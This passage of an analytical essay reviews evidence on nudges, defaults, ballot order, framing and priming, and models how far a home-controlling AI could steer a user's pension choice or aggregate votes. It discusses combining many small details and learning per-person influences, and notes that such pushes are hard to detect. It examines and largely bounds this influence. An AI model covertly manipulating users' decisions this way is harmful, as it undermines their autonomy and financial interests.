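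*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) summarises another 2025 review, which pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudges covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, and it was 0.29 after a correction that averaged several models of publication bias. But it fell to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Such corrections can go too far, according to the review. It also rated most of the 14 meta-analyses as low quality, and combining them doesn't remove their flaws.

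The choice of correction also matters in research on climate-friendly behaviour. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of the effect of information, appeals, nudges and similar methods on green behaviour. The average effect was 0.09 before correction and zero after it, and the data favoured a zero average over a nonzero one by 63 to 1. But when they left out the models that adjust for small studies, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was nearly even.

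Those models assume that small studies report larger effects because of bias. DellaVigna and Linos raise the possibility that, for nudges, some of these effects really are larger. A researcher who talks to people in person can reach fewer of them than one who sends emails, but may influence each of them more. If so, the correction removes some real effects along with the bias.

Even so, the average effect in the climate studies is unlikely to be large. Studies with more than 500 people per group had an average of only 0.03 before any correction for publication bias. Only 11 of the 144 estimates were for nudges in the narrower sense. Their average was 0.17 after correction, but with so few estimates it could also be zero.

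Preregistered studies leave less room for p-hacking. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of preregistered nudge studies in which the average d was 0.23. That is about half the original 0.43, and it may still be too high, because researchers can leave a preregistered study unpublished. Overall, the evidence suggests that the average nudge has a small positive effect, probably below 0.2. For government letters and emails, about 0.05 is a better guess.

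### What can someone gain by choosing the nudge?

The average is the effect to expect from a nudge picked at random, but variation between nudges also matters to someone who can choose which one to use. If the true effects follow the distribution that Maier and colleagues estimated, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.32, about 21% of nudges have an effect above 0.3, and about 45% push people in the wrong direction.

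Suppose a designer has ten possible nudges for one decision and uses the one that looks most promising. If the designer's predictions correlate at r with the true effects, the expected effect of the chosen nudge is about

$$\mu + 1.54\,r\,\tau$$

because the best of ten draws from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect predictions, the expected effect is 0.53, enough to raise a 50% chance of acting to about 70%. If the predictions correlate at only 0.2, it is 0.14, which raises the chance to about 56%. A designer who can't predict the effects at all gets the average of 0.04. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review concludes that researchers and practitioners can't yet reliably predict when a nudge will work, so most of the possible gain is out of reach unless someone can find the best nudge by testing.

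Even perfect predictions may help less than this example suggests. The standard deviation of 0.32 describes effects across cafeterias, tax letters and bedtime messages, and someone trying to influence a single decision can't switch between those settings. In the climate studies, the standard deviation was 0.04 after correction. With that standard deviation and an average effect of zero, the best of ten interventions would raise a 50% chance to only about 52%. DellaVigna and Linos also found limited variation among the government trials.

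None of these reviews estimates how much the father's choice among five pension funds would depend on the way the AI in his kitchen presents them, which is the figure that would be useful here. Szaszi and colleagues warned in 2022 against expecting large and consistent effects from nudges, but they made an exception for defaults.

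## Which small changes to a choice have strong effects, and do they last?

Researchers consider defaults much stronger than the average nudge, largely because automatic enrolment has raised participation in pension plans so much, even though employees can opt out with a form. In some settings, the order of a list, the effort a choice takes and the wording of the options also have much larger effects than the average nudge. But an effect that is strong at first can fade over the following years, and whoever sets a default usually cares about the long-term result.

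### Automatic pensions

A default saves effort, and people sometimes read it as advice. Both give a person some reason to keep it, so a default is less trivial than a scent. How much the advice matters seems to vary. Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, cites experimental evidence that it matters in organ donation, but less evidence that it does in retirement saving and office printing.

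Several of the economists who first showed how strongly automatic enrolment affects participation later measured how much it increases saving. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. The policies applied only to new hires, so the team compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

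On average, the policies raised long-run retirement saving by 0.6% of income. The methods of the early studies, which extrapolated from employees' first year, would have put the increase at 2.6%. For someone who earns $40,000, those increases are $240 and $1,040 a year. The four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment also had an average increase of 0.6%.

Part of the early gain disappears because employees who have to sign up for themselves often do so later and then raise their contributions faster. Many people also reject the automatic increases. In a wider group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third, whereas an earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%. Job changes reduce the gain further. At the nine firms, between 43% and 90% of new hires had left within five years, many of them before they had earned the right to keep all of their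 employer's contributions. Those who left took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

Nine firms are a small sample, and the estimate assumes that employees who leave join similar firms and behave there as they did before. It also treats money people withdraw between jobs as a loss to saving, even if they spent it on rent while looking for work. Andrew Gelman points out in *The Edlin factor strikes again* that a quarter of the original effect is still not zero. Even so, an employer who sets the default has a lot of leverage over whether a new employee is in the plan this year, but much less over how much that employee has saved by retirement.

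### Organ donors on paper

The gap between the immediate result and the final one is even wider for organ donation. Under an opt-out law, adults count as donors after death unless they have objected. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2003 comparison of 11 European countries. On average, 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, against about 15% in the four where donors had to sign up. In the threshold model, that difference is a push of about 3.1 standard deviations, larger than the push from the coin in the phone booth. However, the 98% includes people who never objected because they had never thought about donation.

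Dallacker and colleagues tracked donations from dead donors in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales after these countries switched to opt-out. The odds of donation fell by about 1.7% with the switch, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. One reason the switch had no clear effect is that doctors in many countries still need the family's permission. An opt-out default may even make the family's decision harder, because a relative who did nothing has left no sign of what they wanted. *Do Organ Donations Increase After the Switch to an Opt-out Default?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, mentions an alternative from New Zealand, where people have to say yes or no when they apply for a driving licence.

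Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) are more optimistic. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, they reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time, and concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out, although the default is only one influence among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier studies over time did not account for the general rise in donation. In the five countries they studied, the odds rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. At that rate, the odds would be about 14% higher in the five years after a switch than in the five years before it, even if the law had no effect.

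This is a strong objection to simple before-and-after studies, but Dallacker's team could use only five of the 39 countries with opt-out laws, mostly because older records were missing. *Crowding out effects of opt-out defaults* also looked at countries that had switched and found a rise in dead donors that was not statistically significant. The research may also have missed a drawback of opt-out laws. According to the University of Nottingham's *Opt-out organ donation policies are reducing the amount of living donors* (2025), data from 24 countries suggest that fewer living people give organs under opt-out, which could leave the total supply no larger.

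### Overriding the thermostat

People react differently to a default they can feel. For *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, Brown and colleagues (2013) changed the default thermostat setting in the OECD's offices in winter and recorded what staff chose over six weeks. They found that lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average, and attributed about two-thirds of that, or 0.25°C, to the behaviour of the people in the offices.

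Because staff overrode the larger cuts, they ended up with warmer settings after the default was lowered by 2°C than after it was lowered by 1°C. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected by the default. Brown and colleagues suggest that people notice no difference within a certain range of temperatures, so the default can determine the setting there, and that they start to override it once it takes them outside that range.

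### First on the ballot

Being first on a list saves no paperwork and is often unrelated to quality. California allows an unusually clean test of its effect, because officials there draw the letters of the alphabet at random before each election and list candidates in that order. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the draws to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, did the same for about 23,000 local elections, where ballots carry no party labels.

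| Election in California | Gain in vote share from being listed first, in points |
|---|---|
| Statewide general elections, major-party candidates | none detectable |
| Mayors | about 0 |
| County offices | 0.9 |
| City offices | 1.2 |
| Special districts, which run services such as water supply | 2.0 |
| Statewide primaries, major-party candidates | 1 to 3 |
| Statewide offices without party labels | 2 to 3 |
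| Local finance officers and school superintendents | up to 4 |

Ho and Imai explain the effect with a voter who reads down the list and stops when considering another candidate seems more trouble than it is worth. They will stop early if they know little about the candidates and have no party labels to distinguish them. In a race for president or mayor, most voters have decided before they see the ballot. The average gain in the local elections was 1.5 points, the same gap that would appear if 1.5% of voters took the first name without reading on and everyone else ignored the order.

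Grant's *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge* found a similar pattern in 24 Texas contests from 2014. The effect was large in all but a few high-profile races, and especially large for judgeships and other little-known offices. The order of ballot *questions* seems to matter less. A 2016 article in *Public Choice* covers decades of votes on propositions in California and Texas and finds no advantage for those at the top. Voters answer each proposition separately, so approving the first gives them no reason to skip the rest.

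Many voters apparently take the first name that looks good enough, and few seem to choose the first name blindly. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first gave incumbents about 2.9 points and other candidates 0.9. In school elections, it helped educators more than other candidates. If the father at the kitchen screen reads a list of funds in the same way, being listed first will help a fund most when its name sounds sensible.

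A shift of one or two points can change who wins. Using the same archive of local elections, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) found in *Alphabet Soup* that being listed first on the ballot raised a white man's chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points and a non-white woman's by almost nine. Ho and Imai calculated that ballot order may have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries they studied.

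### The cost of one more step

The effort of changing a setting is a reason to leave it alone, but often a very small one. In an experiment at the University of Delaware, Nelson-Poteet measured what happens when people have to repeat a small step. The study covered 566 dormitory rooms where residents could move the target temperature up or down by as much as 3°F (1.7°C). At about six in the morning, staff remotely reset the thermostats to a cooler default without telling anyone, every weekday in some rooms and twice a week in others. A student who wanted a warmer room therefore had to readjust the thermostat up to five times a week instead of two.

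Staff also lowered the default to -3°F all at once in some rooms, and by a degree a week in others. By the fourth week every default was -3°F. The table shows how the settings in these rooms changed relative to rooms that staff had left alone.

| | Reset twice a week | Reset every weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered all at once | -1.0°F | -1.0°F |
| Lowered gradually | -1.0°F | -1.5°F |

In every group, cutting the default by three degrees lowered the setting by a third to a half of that amount, which is close to the result from the OECD offices. Extra trips to the thermostat made a difference only where the default had fallen gradually. Nelson-Poteet concludes, partly from a survey of the residents, that the effort of repeatedly changing the setting was one of the main causes of the effect, but the table only partly supports this.

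After the resets stopped, a single adjustment would have restored the old temperature for good, but two weeks later the settings were still 0.8 to 1.1°F lower than in the other rooms. Some students had kept the default because they didn't believe they could change it. In a third of all the rooms, nobody touched the thermostat during the experiment.

Economists have also tried to estimate the burden of a step like this in dollars. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Taha Choukhmane that reproduces how employees behave under automatic enrolment if joining, leaving or changing a contribution costs them $250 each time. That is a lot for filling in a form, but the figure comes from fitting a model, so it may also include procrastination and the effort of deciding what to choose. It still suggests that a minor formality can outweigh a benefit of a few hundred dollars that is years away.

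### Six hundred lives

In the disease problem by Tversky and Kahneman, an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One plan will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. A second group of participants reads the same plans described in terms of deaths. Under the first plan, 400 people will die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

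Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life affects them less than the one before. To see how this could reverse a choice, suppose the felt size of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives:

$$\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1 \;>\; \tfrac{1}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 8.2$$

$$\sqrt{400} = 20 \;>\; \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{600} \approx 16.3$$

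The first line compares gains, and the certain plan feels better. The second compares losses, so a larger number is worse and the gamble becomes more attractive.

In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the certain plan when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. That is equivalent to an effect of about 1.4 standard deviations, larger than that of automatic enrolment. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with 36 groups of participants and found an effect about half the original size (d = 0.60). Framing has therefore replicated far better than social priming, though the participants were choosing for imaginary patients and both plans would save the same number of people on average. If the certain plan saved 300 people instead of 200, the wording would probably sway fewer participants.

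Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Both groups showed large framing effects. The effects were no smaller among people who knew about framing, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion. Making participants wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either.

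Knobe argues that framing exposes a clash between stable intuitions. If so, someone could have both intuitions at once. Knobe has both, and also a third intuition that the right answer can't differ between the two versions. Priming, unlike framing, would require a person's judgement of a single description to change because of something like a dirty desk.

This account fits the academics who reported a stable opinion and were still subject to framing, but it fits another result from the same study less well. Participants rated diverting a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when they read this case first, and 4.2 when they had just rated a case in which someone saves the five by pushing or dropping a person into the boxcar's path. The wording was the same both times, so judgements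 of a single description shifted. Knobe could reply that people were trying to be consistent with their previous answer, which is a kind of reason and quite unlike the influence of a dirty desk.

A rival explanation is that the two versions of the disease problem convey different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain plan is better in the first version than in the second, and it is sensible to answer differently. The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014 and found that the framing effect vanished when the text made clear that the numbers were exact.

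If Mandel is right about most participants, they have no contradictory intuitions for Knobe to explain. But missing information is unlikely to explain the whole effect. People who know the disease problem generally know that the two versions are meant to be equivalent, yet familiarity with framing did not reduce the effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study. Both explanations may be partly true. In both, the effect comes from what the words convey about the options, which is what matters most for leverage. An AI could use this by choosing whether to describe a fund's risk as "a 90% chance of keeping your money" or "a 10% chance of losing some of it".

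### Which effects last?

Some defaults keep their effect for years. *Consumer green energy default choice is sticky* quotes research on more than 200,000 Swiss households and 8,000 businesses whose suppliers had made renewable electricity the standard option. About 80% of them stayed with it, and the effects were largely stable for at least four years. Customers notice no difference when they use renewable electricity, so little in daily life would prompt them to reconsider the contract.

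People do change a pension default that takes too much out of their pay. Research Live's *Defaults are not always the silver bullet* describes a trial in which the default contribution was 12% of pay and 60% of employees moved to a lower rate. But Choi and colleagues report no significant increase in opting out among British employees as the minimum default contribution rose in stages from 2% to 8% of income. By the time it reached 8%, though, anyone who left the scheme also gave up an employer contribution of 3%, so employees had a better reason to stay.

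Small changes therefore have the strongest effects on people who have only a weak preference or know little about the options. Weak preferences explain why a one-degree change worked better than a two-degree change at the OECD. Lack of knowledge is why the order of names on a ballot matters in a water board election but hardly at all in a mayoral one. Whether the effect lasts depends mostly on whether anyone can change the choice later. A vote stands until the next election, so even a shift of one or two points can put someone in office for years. Employees can change how much they save many times, and as they do, much of the first year's gain disappears. In organ donation, the family has a later chance to change the decision.

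The father's choice of pension fund meets the first two conditions if he finds the funds equally attractive because he does not understand them. He can switch funds later, but he needs a reason to look again, and a high fee does not cause discomfort as a cold office does. None of these studies measured how long people keep a fund that someone else preselected. The Swiss electricity contracts are probably the closest comparison, and they suggest that many people would keep a preselected fund for years.

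## Can many small influences be combined into a large one?

Most experiments on nudges and priming change one or two details at a time. An AI that runs a home controls the heating, lights, music and everything on the kitchen screen at once, and it could also adjust dozens of smaller details, such as the colour of a button. Together, these changes might strongly affect the father's choice of fund, even if each has little effect alone.

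### The piranha problem

*The Piranha Problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a limit to how many large effects can act on one outcome. The title refers to a folk belief that if you put many piranhas in one tank, you will soon have far fewer. Similarly, the paper argues that many large, independent and predictable effects on the same behaviour cannot coexist.

The simplest of its theorems concerns p factors that vary in people's surroundings, X₁ to Xₚ, and an outcome y, such as walking speed:

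$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} |\mathrm{corr}(X_i, y)| \;\le\; \sqrt{p + \sum_{i \neq j} |\mathrm{corr}(X_i, X_j)|}$$

If the factors are uncorrelated with one another, the sum on the right is zero. If each factor also has a correlation of at least t with the outcome, the left side is at least pt, so

$$t \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

The proof starts by scaling every variable to a standard deviation of 1, reversing the sign of any factor that lowers the outcome, and adding the p factors together. Because the factors are uncorrelated, their variances add up to p, so the total has a standard deviation of √p. Each factor's covariance with the outcome is at least t, so the total's is at least pt. The correlation between the total and the outcome is therefore at least pt/√p, or t√p. Since no correlation can exceed 1, t√p is at most 1.

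This limit is tight for effects of the size that psychologists used to report. At most 22 uncorrelated factors can each correlate with one outcome at r = .21, the average published effect in social psychology. The maximum falls to six at .40, roughly the figure for Milgram's experiments, and to one at .85, the figure for the coin in the phone booth. But the limit applies to factors as they vary in a particular population, and a rare factor can have a large effect without a large correlation. About two-fifths of the callers in the phone booth experiment found a dime. Hardly anyone finds one on an ordinary day, so coins would explain little of the variation in everyday helpfulness even if the original result were right.

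Tosh and colleagues also apply the idea to John Bargh's experiment on old age and walking speed, in which the slowdown was 13%. They imagine 100 influences of this kind, such as words, sounds and chance encounters, each with two equally likely states that differ by 13% in walking speed. On a logarithmic scale, each influence then moves a person's speed up or down by half of log(1.13). Independent influences partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is

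$$0.5\sqrt{100}\,\log(1.13) \approx 0.61$$

Since e^0.61 is about 1.8, details that people don't notice would routinely multiply or divide their walking speed by 1.8. Someone who normally walks at 5 km/h would spend about a third of the time either above 9 km/h, which is a jog, or below 3 km/h. People do not walk like that, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The paper lists five ways out:

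- The influences interfere with one another, so the total varies less than the separate effects imply.
- Each effect is much smaller. With effects of 1%, the typical fluctuation would be only about 5%.
- There are far fewer influences. With ten instead of 100, the typical fluctuation would be about 21%.
- A few influences are large and the rest are tiny.
- Several of the influences are really the same one, measured in different ways.

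Most of these possibilities would make it hard to steer people with trivial details. If the influences interfere, a word that slows people by 13% in one laboratory might speed them up in another. If only a few influences are large, the words in a sentence puzzle are unlikely to be among them. For priming, the replications point to much smaller effects. The theorem cannot show this by itself. Tosh and colleagues say it does not directly call any particular finding into question and that researchers cannot apply it directly to data.

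They also distinguish two ideas that people often confuse. The butterfly effect is that a small cause can have a big effect, while what they call the button-pushing view of psychology requires small causes to have big and *predictable* effects. The music in the kitchen might drown out a phone call from a friend who was about to recommend a different fund. The music would then have changed the father's pension, but it would have given the AI no leverage, because the AI could not have predicted the effect.

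### What if one system sets everything?

The theorem limits how much factors can matter when they vary independently. In an ordinary kitchen, some details favour a given fund and others count against it, so they mostly cancel out. An AI that controlled all of them could set every one to favour the fund. The following calculation, which is not from Tosh and colleagues, shows how large a combined effect their theorem still allows.

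Suppose 100 independent details affect how inclined people are to choose a fund. Each has two equally likely settings and correlates with the inclination at r = .02. That is equivalent to a d of 0.04, the average that Maier and colleagues estimated for nudges. If the settings are left to chance, the details together explain 100 × 0.02², or 4%, of the variation between people, and the standard deviation of their total effect is 0.2. If the AI sets them all favourably, nothing cancels:

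$$100 \times 0.02 = 2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

In the threshold model, setting every detail in favor of the fund would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 98%, and a 5% chance to about 64%. Setting every detail against the fund would cut the 50% chance to about 2%.

If p trivial details each shift behaviour by r standard deviations, their combined shift is typically r√p when they vary by chance and rp when one system sets them all to push the same way. The theorem limits the first figure to at most 1 standard deviation, but the second can still reach √p, which is 10 standard deviations for 100 details. The theorem therefore rules out wild swings in behaviour from chance variation in these details, but it doesn't rule out almost complete leverage for somebody who controlled all of them.

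Tosh and colleagues give an example in which 20 influences each add 0.5 to the log odds of some act and together raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.99. They call this unrealistic because nobody in fields such as marketing or voting can predict individual behaviour so accurately. This is a good reason to doubt that 20 effects of that size exist, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI able to set all 20 influences could control the act. If each influence were equally likely to be on or off, all 20 would be on about once in a million cases, so researchers who observed ordinary behaviour would almost never see that combination.

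The same point counts against the 98% figure. A shift of 2 standard deviations is ten times the typical shift when the 100 details vary by chance. The calculation therefore assumes that effects measured under ordinary conditions still add up far outside those conditions, where nobody has tested them.

It also assumes that all 100 effects are real, that the AI knows which way each one works, that they add up, that people don't adapt, and that one system controls them all. The table shows what happens to a 50% chance when these assumptions fail. The sizes of the failures are illustrations, not estimates.

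| What goes wrong | Shift in standard deviations | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 98% |
| Overlap or adaptation halves the total | 1.0 | 84% |
| Only 25 of the details have any effect | 0.5 | 69% |
| The AI sets 60 details the right way and 40 the wrong way | 0.4 | 66% |
| The AI controls only 20 of the details | 0.4 | 66% |
| Half the effects are real, the AI controls half of those, and it gets three-quarters of them right | 0.25 | 60% |

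The last row makes three fairly mild corrections at once, and they remove seven-eighths of the shift.

### Are there enough effects, and which way do they go?

It is doubtful that many incidental factors have real effects to combine. Even the upper limit on the effect of priming in the independent replications is below the d of 0.04 used in the calculation. Choice architecture offers better candidates, but people will look at only a limited number of features on a page about five pension funds.

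Many details may also act through the same mechanism. If warmth, soft light and slow music all work by improving the father's mood, their combined effect can be no larger than that of a good mood. Suppose the AI improves his mood by 2 standard deviations, a dramatic change, and each standard deviation of mood raises his inclination towards a fund by 0.1 standard deviations. The total shift is then 0.2 standard deviations, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing the fund to 58%. More such details would add nothing unless they improved his mood further.

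It is hard to know the direction of each effect. In a field experiment, a South African consumer lender mailed loan offers and randomly varied the advertising content, interest rate and deadline at the same time. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* reports that some advertising features had large effects, but that it was difficult to predict which would matter most. Demand rose when the letter showed fewer example loans, didn't suggest a use for the money, or included a photo of an attractive woman. IPA's *Marketing Effects in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa* reports that the photo raised demand as much as a 25% cut in the monthly interest rate.

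This is one of the more striking results for a trivial detail in a decision involving real money. But it comes from a test of many features at once, so luck probably explains part of the effects that stood out. A lender relying on intuition might also have listed more example loans and suggested uses for the money, and lost customers as a result. Testing can reveal the right settings, but detecting very small effects takes a great many decisions.

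### Do nudges add up?

Several experiments have tested nudges both separately and together. In a large one in Southern California in the summer of 2014, the economist Robert Metcalfe and colleagues randomly assigned 42,100 households to receive a report about their electricity use at peak times, a report about their overall use, both reports or neither. On three days of peak demand, the peak-time report alone cut use by 3.8% and the general report alone cut it by 2.1%. Households that received both cut their use by 6.8%, slightly more than the 5.9% sum of the separate effects, and Metcalfe concludes that the effects were additive. Both reports gave people information and a social reason to use less, so the result is better evidence about combining messages than about combining physical details such as a scent and a lamp.

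*Combining Digital Nudges in a Charity Context* (Bergram, Ouaazki and colleagues, 2024) tested three nudges on 794 people in Britain, who could give the Red Cross up to 20 pence of their pay for the study. The default nudge preselected 20 pence. The "friction" nudge hid every smaller amount behind an extra menu, two clicks away. The social cue labelled 20 pence as the popular choice.

| Nudges on the screen | Gave the full 20 pence |
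|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Social cue | 23% |
| Default | 33% |
| Default and social cue | 36% |
| Friction and social cue | 39% |
| Friction | 50% |
| Default and friction | 54% |
| All three | 63% |

Together, the three nudges moved people by about 0.9 standard deviations in the threshold model, which is a strong effect. Friction alone accounts for about 0.57 of that, and it involved hiding the cheaper options, which is not a trivial detail. If the separate effects had just added up, about 48% of people would have given the full amount with all three nudges, but 63% did. This suggests that the nudges reinforced one another, although none of the interactions was statistically significant. With only about 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large interaction. The stakes were also tiny, so many participants may have been nearly indifferent.

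Bergram and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. A default and a social cue worked better together than separately in online grocery shopping, but a similar pair seems to have backfired when researchers tried to steer shoppers towards greener clothes. An experiment on whether people would share their location found no consistent pattern.

Manhardt and Duane (2026) report in *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games* that nudges can work against each other. Their 181 participants opened up to ten boxes containing different sums of money and had to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The researchers expected a counter of opened boxes to make people stop sooner, but it made them open 1.3 more boxes on average. People who saw only the counter accepted $192 on average. Those who also saw a cue about what others did accepted $182, the lowest average for any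 combination.

This is weak evidence that the nudges cancelled out. Each of the eight groups had only about 23 people, and in the main analysis the interaction is significant only under a lenient test. The combination lowered the amount people accepted, but it did not significantly change the point at which they stopped, which is the behaviour the counter was meant to influence. The result is better evidence that a nudge can have the opposite of its intended effect, as the counter did.

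Much more data comes from technology companies, which run many experiments on the same users at once. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* looked at four products, each with hundreds of tests running on millions of users, and checked every pair of tests on a single day. It found no interactions in three of the products, and in the fourth it found them in about one in 50,000 comparisons. Interference seems to be rare, though it is possible. For example, red text and a red background might each be harmless alone but make an advertisement unreadable together.

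This supports the assumption that small effects add together, although Microsoft notes that the analysis could have missed small interactions, such as one that changed an effect from 10% to 11%. Also, if many of the tested changes had no effect, there were few effects that could interact. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that small changes to a screen usually cancel one another out.

Stronger measures may reinforce each other. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2025) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Haryana with 75 combinations of text reminders, incentives and local ambassadors for immunisation. The most effective combination used all three, with ambassadors who were good at spreading news, and raised the number of immunisations by 44%. But a payment or a word from a well-connected neighbour gives parents a reason to act, so the result is weak evidence that trivial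 details can be combined in the same way.

### Letting software find the best combination

Two companies have used software to find the best combination of details by testing them on real customers, which is close to what an AI in charge of a screen could do. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (2018) describes a 12-day test of a message that promoted an Amazon service. The message had five parts: a title, an image, a list of bullet points, a button to accept and a link to decline. The image had three versions and the other parts had two each, which made 48 possible layouts.

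The winning layout did 21% better than the median one and 44% better than the worst. An algorithm that chose each part separately settled on the same layout as one that accounted for interactions between pairs, and did so in three days instead of nine. So on a computer screen, the effects of the parts mostly added together. In a follow-up on mobile phones, some pairs interacted, so the best title could depend on which image appeared with it.

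A second test covered far more combinations. In *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (2017), Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues used software from Sentient Technologies, where most of them worked, to redesign a web page that helped people find online courses. The page had nine adjustable elements and 381,024 possible designs. The software started from the existing page, changed one element at a time, then combined the designs that did best. After 60 days and about 599,000 visits, 8.2% of visitors who saw the best design had taken the desired action, compared with 5.6% for the original. In a separate test, the winning design's gain was 43.5%.

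The 43.5% gain came from changing the decisions of fewer than three visitors in 100. In the threshold model, the rise from 5.6% to 8.2% is a push of about 0.2 standard deviations, a tenth of the shift in the calculation with 100 details. The push per element is about 0.02, almost exactly what the calculation assumed, so the totals differ because the software had nine elements rather than 100. To reach 2 standard deviations, it would have needed about 100 elements that mattered as much as these nine, which the designers had presumably chosen because they seemed likely to matter.

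The winning designs also worked partly because they made it easier for visitors who were already looking for a course to see what to do. Their bright backgrounds drew attention to the form, and their buttons said "Get Started" or "Find my Program" where the old one said "Request Info". The same redesign would probably have done less to persuade people who didn't want a course. The company also selected this case to show what its product could do.

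### Do people adapt, and who else has a say?

Miikkulainen and colleagues say that good designs gradually perform worse as seasons and trends change, and they suggest repeating the search every few months. People can also resist directly, as the OECD staff did with their thermostats. Combining more details also gives people more to notice, so an AI that set 100 of them in favour of one fund could lose some of its influence.

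Bergram and colleagues measured how manipulated people felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The median was 2.0 for people who saw no nudges and 3.3 for those who saw at least one. Among people who saw combinations that included friction, those who gave less than the full amount felt especially manipulated. They may have given less because they felt manipulated, or they may have felt manipulated because they had to hunt for the smaller amounts.

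Noticing the nudges did not cancel their effect, since the group with all three still gave the most. When the researchers later let everyone change their donation, only 27 of the 794 changed it, and the nudges had no clear effect on who did. But the typical participant finished the study in five minutes and had at most 20 pence at stake. Someone who lives with the same system for years has more time to spot a pattern and more reason to care about it.

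An AI also rarely controls every influence. The AI in the kitchen doesn't control what the father's sister tells him about her pension, what his employer recommends or what he reads on the train. If a rival system on his phone controlled half of the 100 details and favoured another fund, their effects would cancel, and his chance of choosing the first fund would go back to 50%. The details also serve other purposes. A heating setting that favours one fund might make the room uncomfortable, and the father would then change it. His wife may be sitting in the same room, and a setting that sways him towards one fund could sway her away from it.

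A combined effect is more plausible for wording, order and defaults than for warmth, scent and light, because the evidence for choice architecture is better and a screen is easier to control than a room. One company can decide everything on a screen and show each person something different.

### Moving one person and moving a total

An influence that barely changes any one person's decision can still matter when it reaches many people. In the Californian experiment, a household that cut its electricity use by 6.8% during a few hot afternoons would hardly have noticed the saving on its bill. Metcalfe compares the same reduction to the effect of raising the peak price by nearly 70%. That figure is high partly because people respond little to the price of electricity, but a grid operator would still value the reduction during a heatwave.

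A small shift in votes can change the result of a close election. Suppose a million people vote and candidate A leads candidate B by 50.4% to 49.6%. If some detail moves one voter in 100 from A to B, 10,000 votes switch and B wins by 50.6% to 49.4%. The other 990,000 people vote as they would have anyway. If A had led by 10 points, the same detail would have switched as many votes, but A would still have won.

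Leverage over an election depends on how close the race is as well as on how easily voters change their minds. Even a detail as trivial as ballot order may have decided some of California's primaries. Small influences add up only if they push in the same direction. One system in a million homes could push every household the same way, but if a thousand home systems each favoured a different candidate, their effects would largely cancel.

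If the father would have picked each of the five pension funds with equal probability, a one-point push raises his chance of picking the favoured one from 20% to 21%. The AI can't rely on that to get him to choose it. But if the same system runs a million homes where someone is choosing a pension, the favoured fund gains about 10,000 customers. Neither the father nor anyone else could tell from his choice alone whether he was one of them. Someone could detect the push only by comparing choices across many homes with different settings.

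## Can an AI learn which detail moves which person?

The calculation with 100 details assumed that the AI knew which way each one influences a decision. A human designer often doesn't know this, and usually has to pick one arrangement for everybody. Several writers on technology argue that software has neither limit, because it can test details constantly, adjust them within seconds and set them differently for each person.

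The best-known version of this argument is by the legal scholar Yeung (2017), whose *‘Hypernudge’* compares a speed bump with a navigation app. The bump never changes, and it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding driver. When a driver ignores the app's directions, the app works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Yeung calls a nudge that keeps adjusting like this a hypernudge. A person's own responses and trends among all the other users both affect what that person sees next. The designer can also keep the data for other purposes.

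Some later writers call software in this role an "autonomous choice architect". They argue that arranging a choice means selecting, from a set of possible designs, the one most likely to serve a given goal. A machine can make that selection for millions of people at once.

Yeung describes hypernudges as "extremely powerful and potent", but offers examples rather than measurements. Drivers follow a navigation app largely because its routes tend to save time, which is a good reason to follow it. Yeung also attributes clicks on the top search results partly to priming, but people may simply stop at the first result that looks good enough, as many voters seem to do with a ballot.

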